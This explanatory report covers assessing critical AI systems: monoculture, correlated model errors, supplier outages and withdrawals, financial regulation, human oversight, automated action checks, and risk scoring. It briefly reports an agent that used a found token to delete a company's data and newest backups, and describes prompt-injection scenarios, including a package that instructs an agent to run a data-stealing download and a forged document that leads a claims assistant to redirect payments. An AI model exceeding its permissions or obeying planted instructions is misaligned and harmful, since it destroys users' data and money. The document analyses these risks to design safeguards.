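Farmers who all plant the same crop can lose it to a single disease. By analogy, researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can do harm even without a disaster, and even when the algorithm is better than the people it replaces.

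In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate ranking from a vendor that sells the same list to everyone. The firms hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked person still available.

If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If both use their own recruiters, the second firm can hire its recruiter's first choice unless the other firm already has. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the first choice from a separate ranking is better on average than the second choice from the ranking the other firm used. They also assume that a firm does better when its rival chooses less accurately, because the rival then leaves better people behind. Under these assumptions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters and that each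 firm would rationally adopt whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither adopted it.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. The rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%.

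| Who uses the algorithm | Average value of each firm's hire |
|---|---|
| Neither firm | 6.21 |
| One firm | 6.38 for that firm, 6.14 for the other |
| Both firms | 6.18 |

A firm whose rival uses a recruiter can raise its average from 6.21 to 6.38 by switching to the algorithm. If the rival has already switched, switching too raises the firm's average from 6.14 to 6.18. Both firms therefore switch, and each ends up with an average of 6.18, slightly below the 6.21 it started with.

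The loss is only about half a percent, and an algorithm that put the best candidate first 61% of the time would already beat the two recruiters. The theorem proves that such a trap can exist, but not that it is common or causes large losses. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a different model of hiring and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It doesn't establish how large the loss could be in other models of hiring. The harm to people who are rejected everywhere is therefore probably a stronger reason to worry about shared AI models than a decline in the average quality of decisions.

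### Whether different companies' models make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies would help the lenders' applicants only if the models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with answers from two public leaderboards. They took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

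| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

After allowing for factors such as accuracy, two models from the same company agreed only about 7 percentage points more often on HuggingFace, and 2 on Helm, than models from different companies. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An assessor who counted suppliers would have recorded these as two independent systems.

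Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, and used the ratings to simulate a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none. Some of these people may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% doesn't measure unfair rejections.

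These models are now old, but newer work has found similar patterns in software. In N-version programming, engineers have several teams write the same program independently, then choose the output by vote. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents write 48 versions of a program in three languages. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages for which they could calculate a correlation, 81 failed on exactly the same tests. Many pairs from different agents failed in different ways, so the variety had some value.

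Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports that a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. In the simple model used for the ten lenders, that would correspond to a shared judgement deciding more than half of all cases.

The meaning of such figures depends on the baseline they are compared with. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1%. But if all the errors fell on the hardest fifth of the questions, where each model was wrong half the time, both would be wrong on 5%, even if their errors within that fifth were independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can nearly disappear when the analyst chooses a different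 baseline or a different set of models and questions.

The cause of shared failures matters for choosing a remedy, because a different supplier won't help if the cases are simply hard. It matters less for measuring criticality, because an applicant whom every lender rejects is no better off if the reason is an unusual credit history rather than a shared model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave and checking the result against the failures that matter, because the names of suppliers and model designs are weak evidence of independence.

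### When a shared service stops

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, disrupted services as different as Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and the UK tax authority's website. Customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland also had trouble. Amazon traced the fault, which was in a group of data centres in Virginia, to software that had left the address of a widely used database blank, so other programs couldn't find it. Engineers restored the database in under three hours, but other AWS services that relied on it took most of the day to recover.

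Competing AI services can fail together if they share a supplier. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that filters and speeds up traffic for many websites, cut users off from both ChatGPT and Claude. A firm that planned to use one website as a backup for the other would probably have lost access to both, although the models were still running.

Fallback plans can also interfere with each other. Suppose ten insurers of the same size lose the claims assistant at once. One insurer might find the 30 extra reviewers it would need, but ten would be competing to find 300 people with the same skills. If they all planned to switch to the same second AI system, its supplier might not have enough computing capacity for them. An assessor should therefore ask how many other organizations would use the same fallback.

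### Losing a supplier by decision

A model can become unavailable even if it works perfectly. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two could not agree on how the military could use Claude models. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026.

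On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use for Defense Department work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The bar also covers defence contractors' work for the Pentagon, so a contractor that had no part in the dispute could have to replace a model it was satisfied with.

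The legal position is still unsettled. In August a federal judge in California found a separate designation unlawful. After losing the appeal in September, Anthropic said it disagreed with the decision and was considering further review, according to Huamani.

The designation doesn't stop other customers from using Claude, or contractors from using it for other work. But a decision like this can last for years, whereas an outage usually ends within hours or days. No test of the model's reliability would predict such a decision, so an assessor would have to read the contract and ask which uses the supplier and the customer disagree about.

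A supplier can also change a model while keeping it available. In the majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing national-security functions. This was not a finding that Anthropic had done so or would do so. Ordinary updates are a milder form of the problem. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February describe vendors changing their products at short notice, with little control for the firms that use them. If one update raised the claims assistant's error rate from 5% to 8% of claims, ten insurers would together receive 3,000 more wrong recommendations a month.

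### How authority, dependence and access add up

**Formal authority** adds up when many organisations let outputs from the same model take effect without approval. The assessor should count the people bound by those decisions and check whether their appeals are independent. If a benefits agency and its appeals body used different products built on one model, an appeal might repeat the original error, even though both organisations could truthfully report that claimants had a right of appeal.

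**De facto dependence** adds up across organisations in two ways. First, errors that reviewers miss at one organisation will often get past reviewers elsewhere, because they look just as plausible there. Using a second model to check the first may not help much. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, partly because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Second, organisations that can't do without the system compete for the same replacement staff and suppliers.

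**Operational access** adds up when the same agent holds credentials at many organisations. Suppose 5,000 companies give an email agent permission to send messages and read files. An attacker who finds wording that tricks the agent at one company can try it at the other 4,999. Using different models may not stop the attack. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research in which inputs designed to fool one model also fooled others, to the extent that the models shared structure. The relevant total is therefore everything the agent's copies can reach, even if each company grants only modest permissions.

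### What market shares leave out

Market share is the obvious measure of concentration. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, cites surveys of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. In these surveys, the three leading suppliers of AI models made up 44% of the model suppliers that firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. The three leading cloud suppliers accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use.

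The 44% is a share of the names firms gave, so a chatbot that drafts emails may count as much as a model that screens payments. It would be more useful to know how many critical services each supplier supports and how long its customers would need to switch. The FSB found that few authorities assess how critical AI services are, and it saw little evidence that any examine in depth how easily firms could replace them.

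The figures on critical systems are also percentages of different totals, so they don't show a rise from 16% to 53%. In the 2024 survey, firms rated about 16% of their third-party AI uses as highly material, meaning very important to the business. In the 2026 survey, Wraight reports, third-party AI was in 53% of high-materiality systems. Suppose a bank buys 50 AI systems, of which 8 are highly material, and builds another 7 highly material systems itself. Those 8 are 16% of its third-party systems and 53% of its highly material systems.

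Subcontracting can hide a dependence altogether. The FSB divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and the applications people use. A bank's contract may name only the company that sells the application. That company may rent a model from a second company, which runs it on a third company's cloud. Two banks with different vendors could therefore depend on the same cloud without knowing it. The FSB considers dependencies on suppliers' suppliers, called nth parties, among the hardest to assess because firms have limited ability to monitor AI companies.

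An assessor can start by asking each vendor which model, cloud and region its product uses and whether the product can switch to others, then group the organisation's deployments by the answers. Measuring dependence across a whole sector means combining these records from many organisations, and usually only a regulator can require organisations to provide them.

### What financial regulators do

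Financial regulators already supervise some shared suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets European authorities oversee technology companies they designate as critical to finance. The first list, from November 2025, includes AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

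The UK was slower to use its similar powers. In April 2026 the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, Meg Hillier, complained that the powers were "sitting unused", as Insurance Journal reported in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Treasury then named the first four critical third parties, and oversight began on 13 July. The four are units of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). They must manage risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers during major incidents. The banks and insurers that use them remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

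Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the four, although all four sell access to AI models through their clouds. The regime also covers only the services' resilience. This works well for outages, but a model that gave every bank the same wrong answer without interruption might count as perfectly resilient. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, points out that the Bank of England also expects resilience from important technology suppliers outside the regime.

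International bodies have so far relied on advice. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) consulted on draft practices for AI in finance, which include managing supply-chain and concentration risks and planning for continuity. Linklaters, a law firm, says the practices are not meant to set an international standard. In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, urged preparation for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported. A joint exercise simulating such a disruption could reveal that ten firms' plans all rely on the same backup supplier, which the firms would miss if each ran its own exercise.

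### When concentration helps

A large supplier can often afford better security than its customers can. The FSB lists improved cyber and operational resilience among the benefits of using third parties, and warns that having too many suppliers can make a firm's systems hard to manage. A shared supplier can also fix a fault for all its customers. For example, Railway added a delay after the PocketOS deletion, which also protects its other customers.

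A better shared model can also do less harm than several worse ones. In the example of the ten lenders, a shared model that wrongly rejected 2% of good applicants would leave 2% without a loan, compared with 3% when the lenders have a 10% error rate and share judgement in 30% of cases. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, firms did best when each used a recent model from a different company, even though models chosen at random from a wider range were less alike. When all the firms shared one model, applicants who found jobs got employers they liked more, because favoured applicants could choose among several offers, but this did not help applicants whom every firm rejected.

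Whether a second model is worth paying for therefore depends on which failure an organisation is worried about. If the two models make mostly the same mistakes, comparing their answers will catch few errors. But the second could still keep the work going if the first had an outage or its supplier withdrew it, as long as they run on different clouds and someone has tested the second on the actual work.

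## Choosing safeguards that fit each route

Like a second model, most safeguards help with some failures and do nothing about others. The insurer could try several remedies for its claims assistant:

| What the insurer does | Wrong recommendations that pass each month | Can the assistant change payees' bank details? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 430 | Yes |
| Removes the 32 excess permissions | 430 | No |
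| Doubles the staff's catch rate to 28% | 360 | Yes |
| Declares the assistant advisory | 430 | Yes |
| Removes the permissions and doubles the catch rate | 360 | No |

Removing the permissions might take an afternoon and would prevent the assistant from redirecting a payment, the worst thing it could do, but staff would approve as many wrong recommendations as before. Doubling the share of wrong recommendations that staff catch would be much harder. It would stop another 70 a month, but the assistant could still redirect a payment. Declaring the assistant advisory would change nothing, because the policy already calls it that. If the assistant stopped working, none of these changes would help, because staff could still decide only 4,000 of the 10,000 claims unaided.

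### Limiting what a system may decide

Whoever grants formal authority can usually limit it by rewriting a document. Suppose a city council lets a program decide appeals against parking fines. The council can start by limiting the program to appeals from drivers who say a ticket machine was broken, because the machine's records usually settle the matter. An officer decides the rest, such as an appeal from someone who was rushing a child to hospital.

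A value limit caps the cost of a fault. If the program can cancel at most £5,000 of fines a week, a bug that makes it accept every appeal will cost the council no more than that.

If the program's authority has an expiry date, somebody has to persuade the council to renew it. Otherwise, the program keeps its authority until somebody notices a problem and persuades the council to act. The software must also enforce the date, or the program will go on deciding appeals after its authority has ended.

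In a phased grant, the program gets more authority as evidence accumulates, as in Utah's prescription pilots. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends extending authority for one kind of action at a time. A program's good record with broken ticket machines is little evidence of how well it will handle medical emergencies.

The conditions for each extension need care. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) would allow lighter oversight of AI-written code after 20 consecutive releases without a problem, provided that reviewers reject less than 5% of the work and a compliance team agrees. These conditions are weaker than they look. A system that fails in one release out of 20 on average would still have a 36% chance of completing 20 in a row without a failure. Reviewers who approve everything unread would also have a rejection rate below 5%. The council would learn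 more from a seeded-error test.

A right to contest lets a driver ask an officer to decide the appeal afresh. This corrects individual mistakes, but only for people who know about the right and have time to use it. In the nH Predict case, about 0.2% of patients appealed. The council should therefore also check a random sample of uncontested decisions.

The council also needs a named person who can override the program. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that this person must have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the intention to reduce risk. An override button doesn't guarantee that power because, as Jarmak points out, the software can carry on even after a review records a rejection. The council can test this by having the officer reject an invented decision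 and checking that no letter goes out.

### Helping reviewers find errors

Jarmak argues that a reviewer who skims may be making a rational choice, because checking properly takes far longer than clicking "approve". An organisation should therefore make checking easier, or make it harder to skip, instead of telling people to concentrate.

Adding an explanation to each recommendation often doesn't reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations helped only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. The insurer's staff can check a recommendation to deny a claim more easily if it links to the relevant page of the medical record than if it comes with a paragraph of reasons.

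*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of US court cases, supports this. People reviewed requests for rulings against defendants who hadn't answered a lawsuit. A tool that cited the relevant evidence raised their accuracy by 6.0% and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than a quarter. But the cases contained few defects, so we can't tell how much the tool helped people catch rare errors.

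One safeguard is for a reviewer to write down her own view before she sees the AI's. She then has to look at the case, and anyone can later see whether the AI changed her mind. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) suggests that the AI's influence can be strong. Reviewers of AI-generated video adverts saw an AI's list of possible problems and accepted 75% of its findings about products, although only 46% were correct according to labels from people who hadn't seen the list. On 60 of the adverts, a majority of these reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, compared with an average of 26% for two reviewers who worked without the list. The groups were tiny, and the AI may also have pointed out real problems that people would have missed.

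Experiments on recording a judgement first, and similar ways of making people stop and think, have had mixed results. Jarmak describes one by Buçinca and colleagues, with 199 participants, in which such measures reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it, and the most effective were the least popular. *AI Watchdog* cites another study, with 373 participants, in which three such measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

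In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental effort, but here too participants thought a different prompt was more helpful. The insurer should therefore choose between such measures by running seeded-error tests, not by asking staff which they prefer.

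It should also check that people act on the errors they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They changed their own ratings in 21% of those cases, only slightly more than the 17% when the AI was right. Some may have already given the right rating, but an insurer gains nothing if its staff notice a wrong denial and confirm it anyway.

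**Lowering the workload.** A reviewer with 240 cases in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. If she reviews only the 80 in which a mistake would do most harm, she has six. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues on monitoring AI agents for hidden misbehaviour. Sending people selected cases raised the catch rate by about 15% compared with having them review everything.

However, errors in the cases she doesn't see will get through. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food benefits, varying the AI's chance of flagging a detectable error from 60% to 100%. When people reviewed only the flagged cases, between 17 and 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors. When people also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, between 25 and 27 did. Some ordinary review therefore helps protect against a poor filter.

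Repeating a seeded-error test every few months can reveal a falling catch rate before a patient is harmed. It may also keep staff alert, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, most of the extra vigilance that followed a visible failure disappeared after one correct task. Regular tests are therefore probably better at detecting a decline than at preventing one.

**Keeping up manual work.** The insurer could have each of its 20 reviewers spend a tenth of her time deciding claims without the assistant. A reviewer working manually full-time decides 200 claims a month, so together they would decide 400 a month this way, which would keep their skills and manuals in use. The insurer could also track the assistant's error rate by comparing these decisions with the assistant's recommendations, which would be hidden from the reviewers. About 20 of the 400 recommendations would be wrong. Reviewers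 would have about 6% less time for each of the other claims.

### Restricting what a system can do

The safeguards for operational access work even if nobody is paying attention, but each has gaps:

| Safeguard | How it limits harm | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The system lacks permissions its task doesn't need | Misuse of the permissions it does need |
| Short-lived credentials | A stolen or forgotten key soon stops working | Anything the system does before the key expires |
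| Separation from production | The system works on a copy, and someone decides what goes live | Mistakes that person misses |
| Actions blocked in software | The software refuses the action, whatever the model requests | Harmful actions that nobody thought to block |
| Tested rollback and separate backups | People can restore what the system changed or deleted | Data leaks, and payments that have already gone out |

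The PocketOS deletion shows why one of these safeguards may not be enough. If the token had expired after an hour, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it, but a new token would still have worked. The company's separate testing environment and backups didn't prevent the loss, because the token also gave access outside that environment and the agent deleted the newest backups.

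Jarmak recommends keeping the means of recovery beyond the reach of whatever might fail. In practice, no credential the agent can obtain should let it delete the backups. Someone should also test the backups from time to time by restoring one, since an untested backup may be incomplete.

The controls that Hsu and colleagues list include caps on how fast an agent can act. An agent that can delete only ten records an hour can't empty a database before anyone notices.

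The insurer can remove the assistant's permission to change bank details. Another insurer might need its agent to have that permission because the agent's job is to update those details. That insurer could hold payments for a week after each change and write to the patient at the existing address. The patient would then have time to report a wrong account before the insurer sent any money.

### Do rules requiring human oversight make systems safer?

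*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that these policies have two flaws.

The first flaw is that most people can't do what the policies expect. They follow bad advice and often override good advice, and training doesn't eliminate the problem. Explanations can make them trust wrong answers more. This leads to the second flaw, which is that a rule requiring human oversight makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and gives its owners someone else to blame.

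In one of Green's examples, Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system falsely matched him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the technology companies more responsible than the investigators, because they put such an unreliable system into use.

Green also criticises a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. There is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence, and if it can change one, the court should ask whether it is accurate and fair enough to do so.

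Green would instead make an agency justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it. The agency would need evidence from experiments that people can oversee the algorithm, and approval from the public or an elected body. If the algorithm isn't trustworthy without constant correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Defenders of human oversight read the evidence differently. Sterz and colleagues call it mixed and cite cases in which operators did find a system's errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, to be judged by how much harm it prevents. Oversight also covers more than approving individual outputs. Someone who reviews results over several weeks may find a bias that no single case would reveal, and a seeded-error test of individual recommendations wouldn't measure that ability. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski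 and Price, 2023) argues that policymakers should regulate the whole system of people and machines instead of carelessly adding a person to it.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Green doesn't want to remove people and accepts that recording a judgement first can help. *Keeping an Eye on AI* acknowledges that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. They disagree mainly about the burden of proof, since Green would presume that oversight doesn't work until an agency shows that it does.

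For the claims assistant, Green's presumption seems right, because 430 of the 500 errors get through even though a member of staff confirms every recommendation. Green's advice to improve the system also seems sound here. If staff still caught 14% of errors, halving the assistant's error rate to 2.5% would leave 215 wrong recommendations passing each month, compared with 360 if the catch rate were doubled instead.

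EU law allows either approach. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to override and stop a high-risk system, and that Article 26 requires the organisation using it to assign trained staff with enough authority. An auditor could check these requirements against a list or test whether people catch errors. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) warns that checklists may fall short of the Act's aim of reducing risk. For example, the insurer could meet every checklist requirement for an override button even if staff rarely use it when they should.

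### Replacing human approval with an automated check

If people approve nearly every action an AI agent proposes, software might review those actions better. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting. In this mode, a second AI model reviews many of the agent's actions in place of the user, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains. The second model is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. In October Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would get the same default.

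In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic also checked real sessions from May and June 2026 for actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that did harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

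This is useful evidence from real work, but it doesn't show that auto mode cut the harm by more than half. Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode at random, and people may choose auto mode for different kinds of work. It used another AI model to grade the harm, and examined only sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Suppose the system flagged 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions but 30 in every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse. We have no particular reason to expect flagging rates to differ like this, but the published percentages can't rule it out.

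Outside firms have also tested auto mode. Apollo Research tested it with synthetic attacks, and the share that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. These attacks were deliberately hard, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be lower. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But such attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without permission checks, so the models' own resistance probably explains most of this result.

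Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions one by one, but objects that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a month and one in 10,000 is dangerous. At the rates in that experiment, human approval would let through about 86 of the 100 dangerous actions and auto mode about 11. Even 11 could be too many if one deletes the only copy of a database.

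Willison also doubts that any such check could catch certain attacks. In his example, a software package includes instructions for the agent to download some files before running its tests. The command looks routine, but the program it runs steals the user's data. Willison would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and prefers agents that have no access to harmful tools or sensitive data.

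Auto mode also relies on a second AI system, instead of the user, to check the agent's commands, and both systems come from the same supplier. They may miss the same problems, and one company's decision or outage could affect both. A user who no longer reads commands probably wouldn't notice if an update made the check worse.

The check could also get worse without a change of model. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked for wrong figures in financial drafts. It caught none when it couldn't look anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The sample was small, with only 25 faulty drafts at each level, but a supplier might similarly lower the catch rate by cutting the time its check spends on each action.

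If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. This is a weak fallback, because a user who hasn't been following the work has to judge actions the check has flagged as risky. An organisation that relies on such a check should run seeded-error tests on it, as it would on human reviewers, and repeat them after every update. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

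### Matching strictness to reversibility

Some safeguards slow every case, such as requiring human approval or having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Others require work or money only once or occasionally. A sandbox, which isolates an agent from everything it could damage, lets the agent work without interruptions. But someone has to configure it for each new capability, which is why Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance. Separate backups cost money to store but hardly slow the agent.

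The average benefit of human approval for each action is roughly

$$p \times c \times L,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the action is wrong, $c$ is the reviewer's catch rate and $L$ is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer catches 14% of the wrong ones, and each approval takes two minutes. If a wrong action takes 30 minutes to undo, approval saves about a quarter of a second per action on average, so it wastes nearly all of the two minutes.

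If a wrong action would permanently destroy £500,000 of data, approval saves an average of £70 per action and is worth the time. But it still leaves an average loss of £430 per action, because the reviewer misses 86% of the errors. Irreversible actions therefore usually need something stronger than approval. The organisation could remove the permission, or delay the action so that people can cancel it, as Railway now does with deletions.

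Kang argues that reviewing all AI-written code would use up the time that AI saves, but that the rules in regulated industries require some review. Kang's framework therefore has three levels of oversight. For functions such as credit approval, a person approves both the plan and the release. For other code that affects customers, a person approves only the release. Low-risk internal code goes live automatically, and software monitors it. Kang estimates that this would preserve 84–97% of the speed of AI coding, but the figure comes from a model, not from measurements at a company.

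Reversibility is one of Kang's four criteria, but the decision rules give it too little weight. An irreversible change to a purely internal system can go live automatically if it has no link to a regulated function. A program that permanently erased a company's internal archive could therefore get the lightest oversight.

Light checks on reversible actions also depend on somebody noticing the mistakes, and a patient may not challenge a wrong denial. A patient loses nothing when the insurer wrongly approves a claim, so if staff have time to check only some of the assistant's recommendations thoroughly, they should start with the denials.

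## Combining the findings and deciding when to look again

Before the insurer's directors pay for any of these safeguards, they will probably want a single answer on how critical the claims assistant is, so the assessor has to decide how to combine her three findings. A scale from 1 to 4 makes the options easier to compare. The scale used here is only an illustration, and another assessor could reasonably divide the levels differently.

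| Score | Formal authority | De facto dependence | Operational access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It has no right to decide | People catch most errors and could work without it | It can't change anything important |
| 2 | It decides minor matters | Many errors get through, or losing it would cause delays | It can make changes that people can undo |
| 3 | It decides serious matters, but someone can overrule it in time | Most errors get through, or people couldn't do the work without it | It can do some serious harm that people can't undo |
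| 4 | It decides serious matters, and nobody can overrule it in time | Most errors get through, and people couldn't do the work without it | It can do such harm to many people before anyone steps in |

The claims assistant scores 1 for formal authority because its recommendations are advisory. It scores 4 for dependence because staff miss most of its errors and couldn't keep up with the claims without it. It scores 3 for access because it can change payees' bank details.

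### An average, the highest score or a profile

The average of the three scores is 2.7, a moderate rating that understates how critical the system is. The assistant's lack of formal authority offsets the insurer's dependence on it in the average, but an advisory system's errors can do just as much harm as those of a system with formal authority.

Weighting the scores doesn't solve the problem. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposed risk score for AI systems, is a weighted sum whose weights users can choose. If the assessor gave formal authority 60% of the weight, reliance 20% and access 20%, the claims assistant would score 2.0. If she gave authority 10%, reliance 60% and access 30%, it would score 3.4. An owner who wanted a low score could easily choose weights that produced one.

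Official scores can have the same weakness. Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they automate administrative decisions, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* scores their answers. Questions about the impact on people account for only 52 of the 169 possible points. A system with the worst possible answer to all of those questions, and no other points, would score 31% and count as "moderate impact". In practice, such a system would probably get other points, for example for using personal information, but the scoring doesn't guarantee it.

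*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends publishing the weights before an evaluation and checking how much other plausible weights would change the result. It would use a combined score only to supplement pass-or-fail conditions, so a system can't make up for failing one by scoring well elsewhere. *AURA* (2025), a framework for scoring the actions of AI agents, keeps the average but also reports how concentrated the risk is, which can reveal one or two serious risks behind a low average.

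The highest of the three scores is 4, which correctly identifies the claims assistant as critical. Officials set the security rating of ordinary US federal computer systems the same way. They rate the possible harm from a leak, tampering and an outage as low, moderate or high, and the highest of the three becomes the rating for the whole system.

US national security systems follow a different rule, which keeps the three ratings separate. *Security Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2009), an instruction from CNSS, the committee that sets security rules for these systems, allows 27 combinations of ratings instead of three. CNSS kept the rule in its 2014 edition, explaining that separate ratings make it easier to match safeguards to a system. A public flood-warning service, for instance, has few secrets to protect but must be accurate and always available.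 Under the ordinary rule, its high overall rating would also require strict secrecy controls that it doesn't need.

The same reasoning favours a profile for AI systems. The claims assistant scores 1 for formal authority, 4 for unchecked reliance and 3 for operational access. A system with the profile 4, 1, 1 would have the same highest score but need a different remedy. Its owner should change the rules, while the insurer needs better review, a fallback and fewer permissions. Hsu and colleagues also keep their test results separate instead of combining them into one score. If the directors insist on a single number, the assessor can give them the highest score with the profile beside it. She should also note how many other insurers rely on the same model, which none of the three scores includes.

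### What the highest score misses

The highest score would still be 4 if the assistant had no access. But dependence and access together are worse than either alone, because a wrong output goes unnoticed and takes effect without a person carrying it out.

Suppose an agent at a hospital works out which medicines to order and gets 1,000 orders a year wrong. A careful reviewer stops 90% of the wrong orders, and an inattentive one stops 20%. If the agent can't place orders itself, a purchasing clerk types them in and stops half of the remaining errors. The number of wrong orders that reach the supplier is then:

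| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk places the orders | 50 | 400 |
| The agent places the orders | 100 | 800 |

From a baseline of 50 wrong orders, giving the agent access adds 50 more, and losing the reviewer's attention adds 350. Both changes together add 750, far more than the 400 from summing their separate effects.

*KYA* (2026), a proposed scoring system for AI agents, allows for this by adding up the risks and then increasing the total when certain risks occur together. A particular multiplier would be hard to justify for the claims assistant, so a written scenario is probably more useful. Whenever two scores are 3 or higher, the assessor should describe what could happen if both routes failed at once. For the insurer, she might write that a forged clinic document contains hidden instructions, the assistant changes the clinic's bank details and recommends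 approval, a member of staff confirms the claim without reading the file, and the payment goes to a thief.

### How one route leads to another

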